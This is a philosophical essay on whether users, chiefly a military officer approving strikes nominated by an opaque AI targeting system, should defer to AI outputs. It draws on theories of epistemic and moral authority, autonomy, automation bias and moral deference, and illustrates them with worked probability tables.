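Lange calls the view that an authoritative AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons "AI preemptionism". He grants that the view is appealing because, in narrow fields, some systems are very accurate, do not get tired, and may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts. But he argues that three standard objections to preemption become more serious when the AI system is opaque, meaning that its users cannot follow how it reaches its answers.

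The first is that an authority may have missed something. A human expert's limits are comparatively easy to notice. Lange thinks users will tend to assume that a system with an impressive record and hidden workings has already taken their reasons into account, and so defer to it more completely than they would to a person. The officer makes this mistake if she assumes that a system drawing on so many sources must have noticed the queue.

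The second began with Lackey, who argued that preemption traps people in communities with bad authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists will conscientiously pick white supremacists to trust, and then has no reasons left to correct them with. Jäger replies that such people are not authorities, because a real authority must be better placed to know. He admits that this doesn't help someone who has picked the wrong one. Lange argues that AI makes the wrong choice harder to detect, because a failing system shows no hesitation or doubt, and often has no accessible reasoning that someone could check for contradictions.

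The third comes from Jäger and Dormandy, who think that preemption detaches people's beliefs from good reasons. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger contrasts this with a "Socratic" kind of authority, such as a good teacher who wants pupils to see where their reasons went wrong rather than replace those reasons with her verdict. Lange notes that a doctor who adopts an opaque system's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan it relied on. If she also stops using her own medical reasoning, she loses her own reasons and gets none from the system to replace them.

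Opacity does not make a system less accurate, however, and a strike on a correctly nominated rocket store can destroy it even if no one understands how the system chose it. Lange himself cites the argument that trust in AI depends more on reliable outputs than on transparency. But opacity does prevent the officer from telling whether the system has already used what she sees. She needs to know this to decide how much her doubt should lower her confidence, so I think Lange's first objection matters most for her.

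Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which a system's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, he thinks users should defer by default but withhold deference under four conditions, one of which is that they have independent evidence the system plausibly did not consider. This condition is close to Grundmann's first, although Grundmann defends preemption. Under either rule, the officer should defer about the crates and may use what she knows about the queue. Lange expects few current systems to warrant even default deference, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical validation.

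He also argues that his view preserves human skills, because users have to keep looking for reasons not to defer. In the example, if the officer stops reading pictures for herself and her accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, her doubts become worthless, and a nomination is 95% likely to be correct whether or not she agrees with it. Deferring completely would then lose no accuracy, but only because she could no longer catch mistakes.

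### When both rely on the same faulty data

Suppose a mapping error attaches a picture of a real rocket store to the address of a shop. The system and the officer both read the picture correctly but get the building wrong. Their mistakes are no longer independent, and the more of the system's mistakes arise this way, the less useful her opinion is. The table is again for 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, with the system still right 95% of the time and the officer 70% overall.

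| How the mistakes are related | Nomination correct when she agrees | Nomination correct when she doubts it | Wrong nominations she doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 97.8% | 89.1% | 35 of 50 |
| Half of the system's mistakes come from data that also misleads her | 95.5% | 93.7% | 18 of 50 |
| Her reading adds nothing to the system's answer | 95% | 95% | 14 of 50 |
| All of the system's mistakes come from data that also misleads her | 93.3% | 100% | 0 of 50 |

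In the last case, her agreement slightly lowers the probability that a nomination is correct. Whenever the system is wrong, she is wrong too, so all 50 mistakes are among the nominations she agrees with, and she doubts only correct ones. If she assumed independence, she would be 98% confident in the nominations she agrees with when she should be 93% confident, and she would hold back on the buildings she could be sure of.

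An officer can't tell from the two accuracy figures which row she is in, but it helps to know where her opinion came from. Her agreement with the system is worth very little if she has only read its own list of grounds, but it may be worth a good deal if she has watched separate drone footage. If she learns that tonight's map data is corrupt, she can't rely on either figure, because both are averages over nights when the data was mostly sound.

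### How sure the officer has to be

The normal justification thesis is comparative. A system that is right 60% of the time does better than an officer who is right 55% of the time, but nobody should bomb a building on a 60% chance that it holds rockets. Jäger notes that an authority normally has to be substantially better than the person who relies on it, so being right 80% of the time rather than 78% would not usually be enough. Yet even a system that is much more reliable than the officer may not be reliable enough to act on.

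Suppose the officer's mistakes are independent of the system's. If she approves all 1,000 nominations, she destroys 950 rocket stores and 50 shops. If she approves only the 680 she agrees with, she destroys 665 rocket stores and 15 shops. Rejecting the other 320 spares 35 shops but leaves 285 rocket stores standing, or about eight for each shop. She should therefore reject them if wrongly destroying a shop is more than about eight times as bad as leaving a rocket store in place. If she requires 90% confidence to approve a strike, she treats destroying a shop as nine times as bad, so she should reject them. If she requires only 80%, she treats it as four times as bad and should approve all 1,000.

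Testing the system cannot determine that ratio, because it depends on who is in the shop, who is within range of the rockets, and how much worse it is to kill people by mistake than to fail to protect others.

Her doubts are also useful when she has more than two choices. If another drone pass is possible, she can send the drone to the 320 buildings she doubts, about a third of the total, which include 35 of the 50 shops. She can accept that the system is the better judge of each of these buildings and still have good reason to ask for a second look.

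## How following another's judgment can be one's own decision

An officer who follows a more reliable source may make fewer mistakes, but the decision to strike may no longer be hers. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Wolff (1970) gives the classic argument that people give up something of their own when they do as another says. He wrote about citizens and the state, but he based his argument on a general account of responsibility.

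### Wolff's case against accepting authority

Wolff distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People are responsible for their actions because they can choose them. To take responsibility, they must also try to work out what they ought to do by learning the facts, predicting outcomes, and examining their motives and principles. He thinks anyone who can reason has a continuing obligation to do this, and he calls a person who does it fully autonomous.

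Obedience, in Wolff's strict sense, means doing something because another person said to. Someone who accepts a command as final, without trying to determine whether it is good or wise, has stopped taking responsibility for that act and so forfeited his autonomy. States claim a right to this kind of obedience, but Wolff concludes that no state can have such a right, a position philosophers call philosophical anarchism.

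Someone who forfeits his autonomy still bears responsibility for what he does. Wolff also allows that a person can give up only part of his autonomy. A patient who puts himself in his doctor's hands gives up his judgment about treatment but not about legal matters, and a person could submit to every command except a command to kill. Wolff concludes from the doctor example that giving up autonomy is sometimes reasonable. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. But if a person can set aside the obligation to be autonomous when he has a good doctor, Wolff needs to explain why he could never do so when he has a good government.

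Wolff also describes a passenger on a sinking ship. The captain is giving orders about the lifeboats, everyone else is obeying, and the passenger goes along because disobedience would cause confusion. Wolff does not count this as obedience, since the passenger would do the same if the crowd had started following another passenger. The passenger has treated the orders as a fact about his situation and made up his own mind.

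An officer might describe her approval in the same way, saying that the system nominated the building, that its nominations are usually right, and that she took this into account. But the passenger can see for himself why he should do what the captain says, while an officer who sets aside her own reading of the picture can't see why this building is a rocket store. She has judged how reliable the system is and relied on it to classify the building, so Wolff's argument applies to her unless judging the system's reliability counts as trying to determine what she ought to do.

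Robert Paul Wolff's remarks on advice suggest that following another's judgment doesn't count as making one's own decision. He writes that a responsible person learns about his moral obligations as mathematicians learn from each other, by hearing arguments whose validity he can recognise, and not as people learn from an explorer, by accepting accounts of things they can't see. But this contrast is about moral obligations, and even a very responsible person may have to rely on an explorer for facts such as where a river is.

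### Raz's reply and Gur's assessment

Raz thinks that following a guide can be a person's own decision if she has judged the guide herself. A guide meets his normal justification thesis if she will conform better to reason by following it. If she has good grounds to think a guide meets this condition, her own reasoning supports following it.

Raz limits this to matters where getting a better outcome is more important than deciding for oneself. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* quotes a passage in which he wrote that accepting authority in such matters is "the right way to discharge one's responsibilities" and not an abdication of them. The same passage describes an investor who follows an expert's advice in one case, where he knows the expert does better, but not in two others where he lacks that confidence. A person can therefore decide in which cases to accept a guide.

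Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, points out that Raz does not deny the moral importance Wolff gives to autonomy, and argues only that people can reconcile it with authority. Gur concludes that even if Raz succeeds, some of the tension between autonomy and authority remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another.

This fits the officer. Trusting the system gives her control over whether her strikes hit their intended targets, and she no longer works out for herself what this building is. That may be a good exchange, but if the brother of a man killed in the strike asks why she treated the building as a rocket store, she can tell him a good deal about the system's record but very little about the building.

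Gur also connects the puzzle to real dangers in hierarchies, quoting the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who studied obedience to harmful orders. Milgram thought the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority was that people lose their sense of responsibility. On Wolff's view they are still responsible, so an officer could be responsible for a death without feeling responsible.

### Deferring as something a person does

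*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* gives a different reply, based on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. It holds that deferring is itself an act, which a person can do well or badly and is responsible for. Suppose a colleague asks a lecturer whether he attended all of last year's faculty meetings. He isn't sure about December, but he remembers that someone took careful notes, so he checks the minutes. It would be absurd for the colleague to protest that she wanted to know what *he* thinks, because he used his own memory to decide whose notes to trust.

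People who follow instructions have to apply them to the case at hand, which is why Anscombe wrote that "one can hardly escape being one's own pilot". An adviser can supply every premise of a plan without supplying its aim. A financial adviser may point out that owning a launderette would make his client wealthy and that there is room for one in a certain place, but she will open it only if she is trying to get rich. Similarly, someone can have a list of every rocket store in a town without aiming to destroy them.

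This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that deferring removes responsibility, but Wolff didn't think it does. He complained that people who obey stop trying to find out what they ought to do. The essay's examples include a student who skips the reading and goes along with her professor out of laziness, perhaps without noticing that she is deferring. In Anscombe's sense, she is as much her own pilot as the lecturer with the minutes. So the officer who approves a nomination has done something, but we need a theory of autonomy to explain why one act of deferring might be more fully her own than another.

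### Endorsement, answerability and self-trust

According to procedural theories of autonomy, whether a choice is autonomous depends on how the person came to have the beliefs and desires she acts on and how these fit with the rest of her mind, not on what she chooses. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes three conditions that such theories typically impose. The person must be able to reflect with at least minimal rationality. She must endorse her motives, or at least not feel alienated from them. And her reflection must be free of influences that subvert it, such as manipulation, coercion or subliminal cues.

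For Gerald Dworkin, autonomy involves the ability to examine one's motives critically and to change them if one wants to. An officer would meet this standard if she has thought about her habit of trusting the system, could drop it, and decides to keep it. John Christman also considers how a motive was formed. Suppose the officer trusts the system because her training course showed her only its successes, and she would reject that trust if she learned how the instructors had put the course together. On Christman's view, her trust is not autonomous, even if she is comfortable with it.

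After calm reflection, and with nobody manipulating her, an officer might endorse approving everything the system nominates and never looking at a picture again. Even then, she may have to count as autonomous under a procedural theory.

On Andrea Westlund's stricter theory, a self-governing person must be disposed to answer when others challenge the commitments she acts on. One of Westlund's test cases is a wife who defers to her husband in everything. If the wife can respond to a challenge with her own reasons for living this way, her deference may be autonomous. If she can only refer back to what her husband thinks, even about why she should defer to him, it isn't. An officer resembles the wife in the second case if, when someone asks why she trusts the system, she replies that it gave the nomination a high confidence score.

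Paul Benson requires a person to see herself as competent and worthy to answer for what she does. He discusses the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband tricks his wife into believing that she is losing her mind. She can still reflect and has desires that she endorses, but she no longer trusts herself to decide anything. An officer fails Benson's requirement if she has come to feel that she has no standing to disagree with a machine. She does not fail it merely by knowing that she reads pictures correctly eight times in ten and the system nine, since that is an accurate opinion of one of her skills.

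### When following automated advice impairs autonomy

Jovchevski and colleagues draw on both kinds of theory to argue that some deference to automated advice impairs autonomous agency. They concede that such deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task whose results people can't check in a reasonable time, if at all. They say human intervention might even be undesirable in those cases. They object to what they call strong automation bias, which is following a system after looking at evidence that the system is wrong.

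In their main example, software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has a significant smoking history, both of which he knows are established warning signs. He judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient without follow-up because he believes the system has more authority on the question than he does. They argue that his action conflicts with his own belief, so it fails the minimal consistency that procedural theories require.

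As they acknowledge, this covers only people who are sufficiently confident in their own assessment, and it may cover even fewer. A radiologist can consistently believe that a nodule's edges look malignant and that, given the software's record, the nodule is probably benign. Similarly, an officer can think that a building looks like a shop and, after weighing her reading against the system's, put the chance that it is a rocket store at 69%. She is inconsistent only if she concludes, after weighing all the evidence, that it is probably a shop and approves the strike because it is a rocket store.

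For people who are less sure of themselves, Jovchevski and colleagues appeal to the ability to revise one's beliefs. Trust in a system rests largely on how often it is right, so evidence of its mistakes should weaken that trust. If the trust never changes, they suspect the person doesn't hold it autonomously. A single mistake proves little, because a system that is right nine times in ten, and whose mistakes are independent, has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in any ten buildings. But its chance of making four or more is only about 1%, so an officer who learns that four of her last ten nominations were wrong, and trusts the system exactly as before, is no longer responding to evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues think there is a threshold beyond which unchanged trust is no longer autonomous, but they don't specify it.

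Jovchevski and colleagues' argument from self-trust is mainly about institutions. If operators have to justify every departure from a recommendation at length, disagreeing takes more work, so they use their own judgment less often and gradually lose confidence in it. The reputation of computers adds to this. In an experiment they cite, 84 college students rated the same advice as more objective and rational when told it came from an expert system than when told it came from a human. They conclude that people who follow a system against the evidence may no longer see themselves as legitimate authorities on the decision. That may be true of many operators, but we can't infer it from deference alone, because an officer can be sure the decision is hers and choose to follow the system.

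They also argue that when lives are at stake, operators must be able to justify a decision with reasons specific to the case, and that the system's general reliability alone is not enough. This fits awkwardly with their concession, because where nobody can check an identification, the system's record may be the only reason anyone could give for believing it. But the officer can still explain why she thought the record applied to this building, what she made of the evidence against the identification, and why she thought the strike was worth the harm.

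### Ulysses at the mast

People sometimes decide in advance to disregard what they will think later. Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begged for release. Dworkin uses the story to show that a loss of liberty can serve autonomy, because the ropes hold Ulysses to what he wanted on reflection. (Ulysses was also deferring. He knew about the Sirens only because the goddess Circe had told him, and the plan was hers.)

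An officer can do something similar. On a quiet afternoon, with the trial results in front of her, she might decide to use the system's identifications of buildings instead of her own on night shifts, because she knows she reads pictures badly when she is tired and frightened. A strike that follows from this rule comes from a judgment she made when she could think clearly, even though she makes no fresh judgment about what the building is.

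The comparison with Ulysses fails if the officer learns something new. Ulysses could be sure that nothing he felt while the Sirens sang would be a good reason to steer towards them. But an officer who notices what may be a queue of customers at the gate has information she couldn't have had that afternoon, and a rule that required her to ignore it would make her decision worse. So the rule needs exceptions. She might decide beforehand to ignore her doubts about crates but to stop for a queue or a red crescent.

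She is still responsible for what she does under the rule she bound herself to, as is the patient in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* who promised his insurance company that he would follow his doctor's advice.

### Four conditions for an authored decision

An authored decision is one that is the agent's own because it comes from reasons the agent holds and can answer for. When someone defers, many of those reasons are about the source. This suggests four conditions:

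1. She has reasons for trusting the source.
2. She has set limits on the trust.
3. She remains ready to withdraw it.
4. She is willing to answer for the result.

If she has no reasons to trust the guide, Raz's reply to Wolff doesn't help her, because her own reasoning gives her no grounds for following it. The guide's own assurance can't be her only reason, or she is in the same position as the wife who can only quote her husband.

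Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer whose example shows why deference also needs limits. He thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. He knows that the data behind his scoring system include too few people with such incomes, yet he accepts its high-risk label because the system has generally served him well. He has a reason for trusting the system, but he relies on it in a case where he knows it is weak.

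Readiness to withdraw trust distinguishes trust that responds to evidence from trust that would persist whatever the evidence. The requirement that the officer be willing to answer for the decision comes from Westlund, and it rules out an officer who treats the system as the one who decided.

### A patient, a navigator and a coin

A woman who needs a new heart valve chooses a surgeon who has done the operation hundreds of times, consents to that operation and no other, and accepts that she may not survive it. She can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, but after that she can't withdraw her consent for several hours. It would be odd to say the decision stops being hers when she falls asleep. Readiness to withdraw therefore can't require the power to stop at every moment. It is enough that she chose to be unable to stop for a time, knowing roughly how long that would be. The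 approving officer can't use this reasoning during her eight minutes, because she is awake and can still refuse.

Wolff would say that the patient has reasonably forfeited her autonomy. Under the four conditions, she is the author of the decision to have the operation but not of the decisions within it, such as where to cut. This is close to Gur's view that one part of autonomy gives way to another.

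A ship's navigator reads her position from a satellite receiver dozens of times a day without thinking about why she trusts it. She can still be acting responsibly, since Wolff himself allows that responsible people need not always deliberate. If someone asked, she could say that the receiver has agreed with lighthouses and depth soundings for years. She relies on it to tell her the ship's position, not whether the chart shows every rock. If the water is ten metres deep where the chart shows sixty, she stops relying on the receiver.

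But suppose the receiver loses its signal far from land and keeps displaying an estimated position without an alarm. She would stop trusting it at once if she knew. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems often leave their users in this situation. A radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding his breath and pause the scan, and pilots learn by heart what to do when an indicator lights up. Most AI systems give no comparable sign, and they can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Users have little besides general claims about reliability, so they can't tell when to question the system instead of relying on it. The paper counts this as a loss of competence and therefore of autonomy.

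Readiness to withdraw therefore requires a way to find out that the source has failed. An officer who would drop the system if she saw it fail, but never learns what her strikes hit, is not ready in any useful sense. She also needs enough skill to recognise a failure. Buijsman and colleagues don't think every loss of skill matters. They say a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if she produces better code with AI. But a navigator who has forgotten how to take a bearing from a lighthouse is worse off, because she has lost a way of catching the receiver's mistakes.

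A dispatcher with one ambulance and two equally urgent calls might toss a coin to give both patients the same chance. The decision is still his, because he uses the coin only for ties, would ignore it if one patient got worse, and can explain himself to both families.

Suppose an officer tosses a coin to decide whether the building is a rocket store. She might do this only when she is undecided, be ready to stop if new pictures arrive, and be willing to take the blame. But she cannot justify the strike to people who ask why she destroyed the building, because how a coin lands has nothing to do with what is inside. Being willing to answer for the strike is not enough, because her reasons for relying on a source have to bear on the question she lets it settle. She is still responsible for the strike, as Wolff's obedient citizen is responsible for what he does.

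Someone can also meet all four conditions and be wrong. If the testers ran careless trials and overstated the system's reliability, an officer may trust it for good reasons, within sensible limits, and still make their own decision to strike what turns out to be a shop.

### An officer who never chose the system

The patient chose her surgeon, and the dispatcher decided to toss the coin. An approving officer is more likely to be assigned to a system that her army has already chosen and put into use. Nobody asks her whether she trusts it, and she can't exchange it for another.

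It may matter less than it seems that an officer didn't choose her targeting system. Nobody chooses to trust their own memory either. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* quotes Anscombe's remark that a man couldn't judge the past at all without relying on his memory, though only a fool thinks it is the last word. People can check their memory, and an officer can check the system in a similar way. For her first month, she can write down what she thinks each building is before she looks at the system's nomination. She can also ask which buildings the trials covered and find out what the strikes hit. If the system does well, she has her own reasons for following it, even though someone else decided she would have it.

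The case is harder if the trial results are secret or she has no time to look at them. Suppose the army has told her only that the system passed its tests. This gives her some reason to trust it, just as patients rely on hospitals to check their surgeons. But it doesn't tell her whether the tests included small buildings at the edges of towns, so she can't set limits. She may not be to blame for that. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count an error as automation bias if an unreasonable workload kept the operator from checking. But blaming whoever set the workload doesn't make the decision any more hers.

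She may also approve nominations without trusting the system at all. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable at predicting behaviour. They preferred to use them anyway because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. The paper also describes doctors who hesitate to depart from a prescribing system's recommendations because the system may flag them as overprescribers, and they could then lose their licences. An officer who has to write a page to reject a nomination but only click to approve it is under the same kind of pressure. Avoiding trouble is her own reason and may fully explain the click, but she could not offer it as a reason to the families of the dead.

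On Owens's view, if a colonel has ordered an officer to accept the system's identifications, the colonel is responsible for her reliance on them. Owens also takes acting freely to mean being answerable for what one has done, so an order that relieves the officer of responsibility takes away some of her freedom. Wolff would object that she remains responsible whatever the order. On both views, the identification is not her own judgment, though she can still decide for herself whatever the order leaves open.

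An officer who can't see the evidence, set limits or reject a nomination without penalty could still refuse the whole task. In many armies refusing would end her career or bring her before a court martial, so if she carries on with the task, that is weak evidence that she trusts the system.

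## Deferring on facts and deferring on moral questions

When the officer relies on the system to identify a building, she defers on a matter of fact. Suppose the software also rated the deaths of up to four neighbours as acceptable, and she approved the strike because of that rating, without knowing why that many deaths would be acceptable. Relying on that rating seems odder than relying on the system about the rockets, even if it had an excellent record on both.

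Philosophers usually study this contrast in cases with lower stakes. Suppose Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has come to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend she knows to be reliable tells her so. Few people would object if she had taken the friend's word that animals can suffer. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim made without reasons "pure" moral testimony, and accepting such a claim because another person made it is moral deference.

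One explanation of the oddity is that there are no moral facts to know. Hills replies that Eleanor should then make no moral judgments at all, whereas people who find her behaviour odd think she should make up her own mind. The philosopher Sarah McGrath sees the oddity as a problem for anyone who does believe in moral facts. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she asks why, if some people know more about morality than others, just as some know more about geography, it should be odd to ask them.

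Part of McGrath's answer is that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a forecaster by seeing whether it rains, but people can check a moral adviser only against their own moral reasoning. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, objects that people have no independent check on their own moral judgment either, so the lack of one gives them no reason to prefer their own judgment to a friend's. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that moral deference is suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone no better informed than oneself. If so, it should stop being suspicious when the adviser does know better.

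### Understanding why an act is right

Hills thinks the officer would still lack moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words and reach the right verdict in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice and can rarely get them from being told a verdict. An officer who has learned only that tonight's strike is acceptable will not know whether a strike is acceptable tomorrow, when the store is half empty and six people live next door.

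Hills also argues that deference makes a right action less creditable. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and found moral worth only in the first. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right. McGrath agrees that if someone does the right thing without understanding why it is right, "this detracts from the status of her action".

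Neither objection applies to deferring on ordinary facts. An officer can learn from someone else that a building holds rockets and still understand why rockets aimed at a town are a reason to act.

Hills presents moral understanding as an ideal, but concedes that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. She cites a case from Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women he knows when they tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see it himself.

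Asking for advice once also differs from asking habitually. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that repeated moral deference is bad to the extent that it replaces practical deliberation, which people must exercise to develop. An officer who accepted a rating of civilian harm for thirty nominations a night would soon have little practice in judging that harm.

An officer may be able to use software without this loss. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) contrast telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window. They want artificial moral advisers to do the equivalent of pointing, by asking questions that lead users to see the reasons for themselves. A targeting system could similarly point the officer to the people next door and show her what the blast would do at different hours, without rating the strike.

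### Why people ask for moral advice

Sliwa thinks there is nothing wrong with moral deference as such. People often take moral advice, for the same reasons they take medical advice. A doctor may ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray because she badly wants the friend to be healthy. A girl whose friends are playing pranks on a newcomer may ask someone else whether it has become bullying, because she knows she makes excuses for them. An officer who lost friends to a rocket last week has a similar reason to ask someone else how much danger to people near the target is acceptable.

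Sliwa attributes what is disturbing in these cases to features other than the deference itself. Sometimes the person is ignorant of something everyone should know. In one of her examples, Sam telephones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. It is shocking that he needs to ask, but since he does, he is right to ask. His ignorance makes the rescue less admirable, and gambling on his own judgment would not have made him more admirable.

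Sliwa describes a woman who takes every hard moral decision to her mother and blames her mother when one turns out badly. She wants someone else to decide so that she can avoid responsibility, which is different from seeking advice. Sliwa's defence therefore doesn't cover an officer who wants a rating so that she can point to it afterwards.

Sliwa thinks the trouble in Eleanor's case is that thoughtful people disagree about eating meat. Even a generally reliable friend may not be reliable on such a controversial question, just as one expert's word can't settle whether a disputed painting is a Monet. This limits how far Sliwa's defence can help the officer. Nobody needs an adviser to know that destroying one rocket doesn't justify killing a hundred people, and in the cases where the officer would want advice, experienced people are likely to disagree. Hills accepts that features such as controversy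 explain some of the oddity of moral deference, but considers it an open question whether they explain all of it.

### Enoch's argument from risk to others

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that moral deference can even be a duty. An officer ought to keep the risk to her soldiers low, so when she doesn't know whether a bridge will hold a convoy, she asks an engineer. Enoch holds that people ought, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, whether they are unsure of the facts or of what is right.

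Suppose the officer and a colleague have each judged 50 hard cases about civilian harm, and she got ten wrong and he got five wrong. If she relies on her own judgment, she can expect to do wrong about twice as often as if she followed his. So, other things being equal, she ought to follow his judgment, even when she can't see why he is right.

If she refuses his better advice so that she can decide for herself, she exposes other people to a greater risk that she will wrong them. Her five extra mistakes would kill neighbours in strikes that should not have happened, or leave people to be hit by rockets that she should have destroyed. A critic will say that other things aren't equal, because by following him she gives up some of her autonomy and a chance to understand. But people have much less right to risk others' lives for the sake of independence than to risk their own.

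This is a powerful argument if someone really has a better adviser, but that is hard to know. Somebody had to mark those 50 answers right or wrong, using their own moral judgment. The officer may still have good grounds for trusting a colleague, such as having seen him judge well before, but she has fewer for trusting software. If its answers match those of a panel of experienced officers in nine cases out of ten, that shows how well it imitates the panel, so at best she would be deferring to the panel about a case the panel never saw. Counting mistakes also ignores how serious they are. If each of the colleague's five mistakes killed 40 people and each of her ten killed one, she should not follow him.

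Enoch agrees that something is fishy about moral deference, and traces it to the emotions that go with moral judgments. An officer who holds fire because these four people would die is responding to them, while one who holds fire because an adviser called the strike wrong cares about avoiding wrongdoing, whatever that consists of. The neighbours survive in both cases, though it is natural to prefer the first officer. Enoch notes that the same unease extends to opaque moral evidence in general, which would include an unexplained rating.

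His argument supports deferring to advisers because they are reliable, but people may not choose advisers for their reliability. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had participants use a language model that first gave either sensible or inappropriate advice, and then advised them on everyday moral dilemmas. The model's earlier performance made no difference to how persuasive its later advice was. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have put people off. Participants seem to have judged only whether each answer looked good enough. The dilemmas were about things like self-interest and generosity, so trained officers might behave differently when deciding on a strike. But if they accepted advice in the same way, the habit would not reduce the risk to anyone.

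### The independence condition and the decision to kill

Raz's independence condition requires that getting a matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. This leaves room for decisions that people should make for themselves even if others would make them better. A woman's choice of husband would normally fail the condition. Her parents may be better at predicting whom she would be happy with, but much of the value of the choice lies in its being hers, and she is the one who has to live with a mistake.

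Deciding to kill differs from choosing a husband in more than its weight. A woman choosing a husband has an interest in deciding for herself and bears most of the risk, whereas an officer who approves a strike puts other people at risk. If the officer's only reason to make the decision herself is her own autonomy, then getting it right matters more as more lives depend on it, and the condition permits her to defer.

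Another possible reason concerns the people the decision affects. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that where life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity can require a moral agent to own the decision, even if human experts agree that an AI system's answer is right. Susienka focuses on judges, doctors and citizens, who already have obligations to the people they decide about. It is less clear that an officer has this kind of relationship with strangers in an enemy town, though they may have claims on her for other reasons.

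Even if Susienka's argument extends to war, it requires that someone own the decision, which is different from Raz's condition. A colonel could own it instead of the officer, and whoever owns it can still take advice, just as a judge who accepts a pathologist's finding about the cause of death still owns the sentence.

It also helps to apply the independence condition to each question separately. An officer who insists on judging for herself whether the crates hold rockets gains very little, and may destroy a shop by mistake. People are likely to want a person's own judgment on the other question, whether anyone should be killed because of the rockets.

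### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that something would be wrong with autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake. They compare such a weapon with a soldier who hates people of a certain race and enlists to kill them. He obeys the laws of war, but they think something is still wrong with his killings because he doesn't kill for the reasons that could justify it. They think a machine can't act for those reasons either, because it lacks the beliefs or attitudes involved in treating something as a reason.

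A targeting system differs from such a weapon because a person who can act for the right reasons makes the final decision. She acts for the right reasons if she strikes to protect people from the rockets and judges that this justifies the danger to the neighbours. She can do this even if she learned about the rockets from software, just as a surgeon who relies on a laboratory report still operates for the patient's sake. But if she approves the strike because the software rated it acceptable, the danger to the neighbours may play no direct part in her reasoning.

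Purves, Jenkins and Strawser don't call for an absolute ban, because they accept that other reasons could outweigh their objection, for example if the machines made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have found it hard to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him. So a lack of the right reasons counts against a decision, but it can't show that an officer must reject advice that would save many lives.

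### Moral choices inside a factual answer

Identification is the most clearly factual of the three questions in a strike, while lawful status is partly factual and partly moral. Suppose a drone follows three men from the building. One fires a rocket, another drives the truck that supplies the launch site, and the third cooks for the crew. The officer might know exactly what each man did and still be unsure which of them she may attack. The law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, but someone must decide what counts as direct. If she asks a lawyer how courts and states have interpreted the rule, she is deferring on a fact. Where they haven't settled it, the lawyer has to judge who should be open to attack. If software labels the driver a fighter without explanation, the officer can't tell how much of the label is observation and how much is interpretation.

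The third question divides more neatly, into a forecast of the deaths and an evaluation of whether they are too many. But the identification can also hide an evaluation. Suppose a system accurately estimates how likely each of 1,000 buildings is to be a rocket store, and every building that isn't one is a shop. It scores 400 buildings at 95%, 300 at 80% and 300 at 60%. The officer doesn't see these scores, because her screen just labels every building above a threshold "rocket store", and somebody else chose the threshold.

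| Threshold | Nominations | Rocket stores | Shops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 75% | 700 | 620 | 80 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 75% adds 240 rocket stores and 60 shops, so whoever lowers it accepts losing one more shop for every four more rocket stores. Lowering it again to 50% adds only three rocket stores for every two shops. An engineer may have chosen the threshold to produce a convenient number of nominations, without thinking about shops. The officer sees the same two words in every case, and if she takes them as fact, she accepts a trade-off without knowing that anyone has made one.

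If the screen showed the scores, she could apply her own threshold, but she still wouldn't see the choices built into the scores. If the people who prepared the training examples marked supply drivers as fighters, a high score for "fighter" may mean only that a man resembles a supply driver. An estimate of two to four civilian casualties may count only deaths and leave out people who would lose their legs or their water supply. An officer can reasonably defer to these outputs only if she knows what they measure.

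### Choices that reasons do not settle

The arguments so far assume that there is a right answer about civilian harm. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, examines choices in which the reasons may not favour any one option. He uses Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet they don't seem exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, and often it wouldn't.

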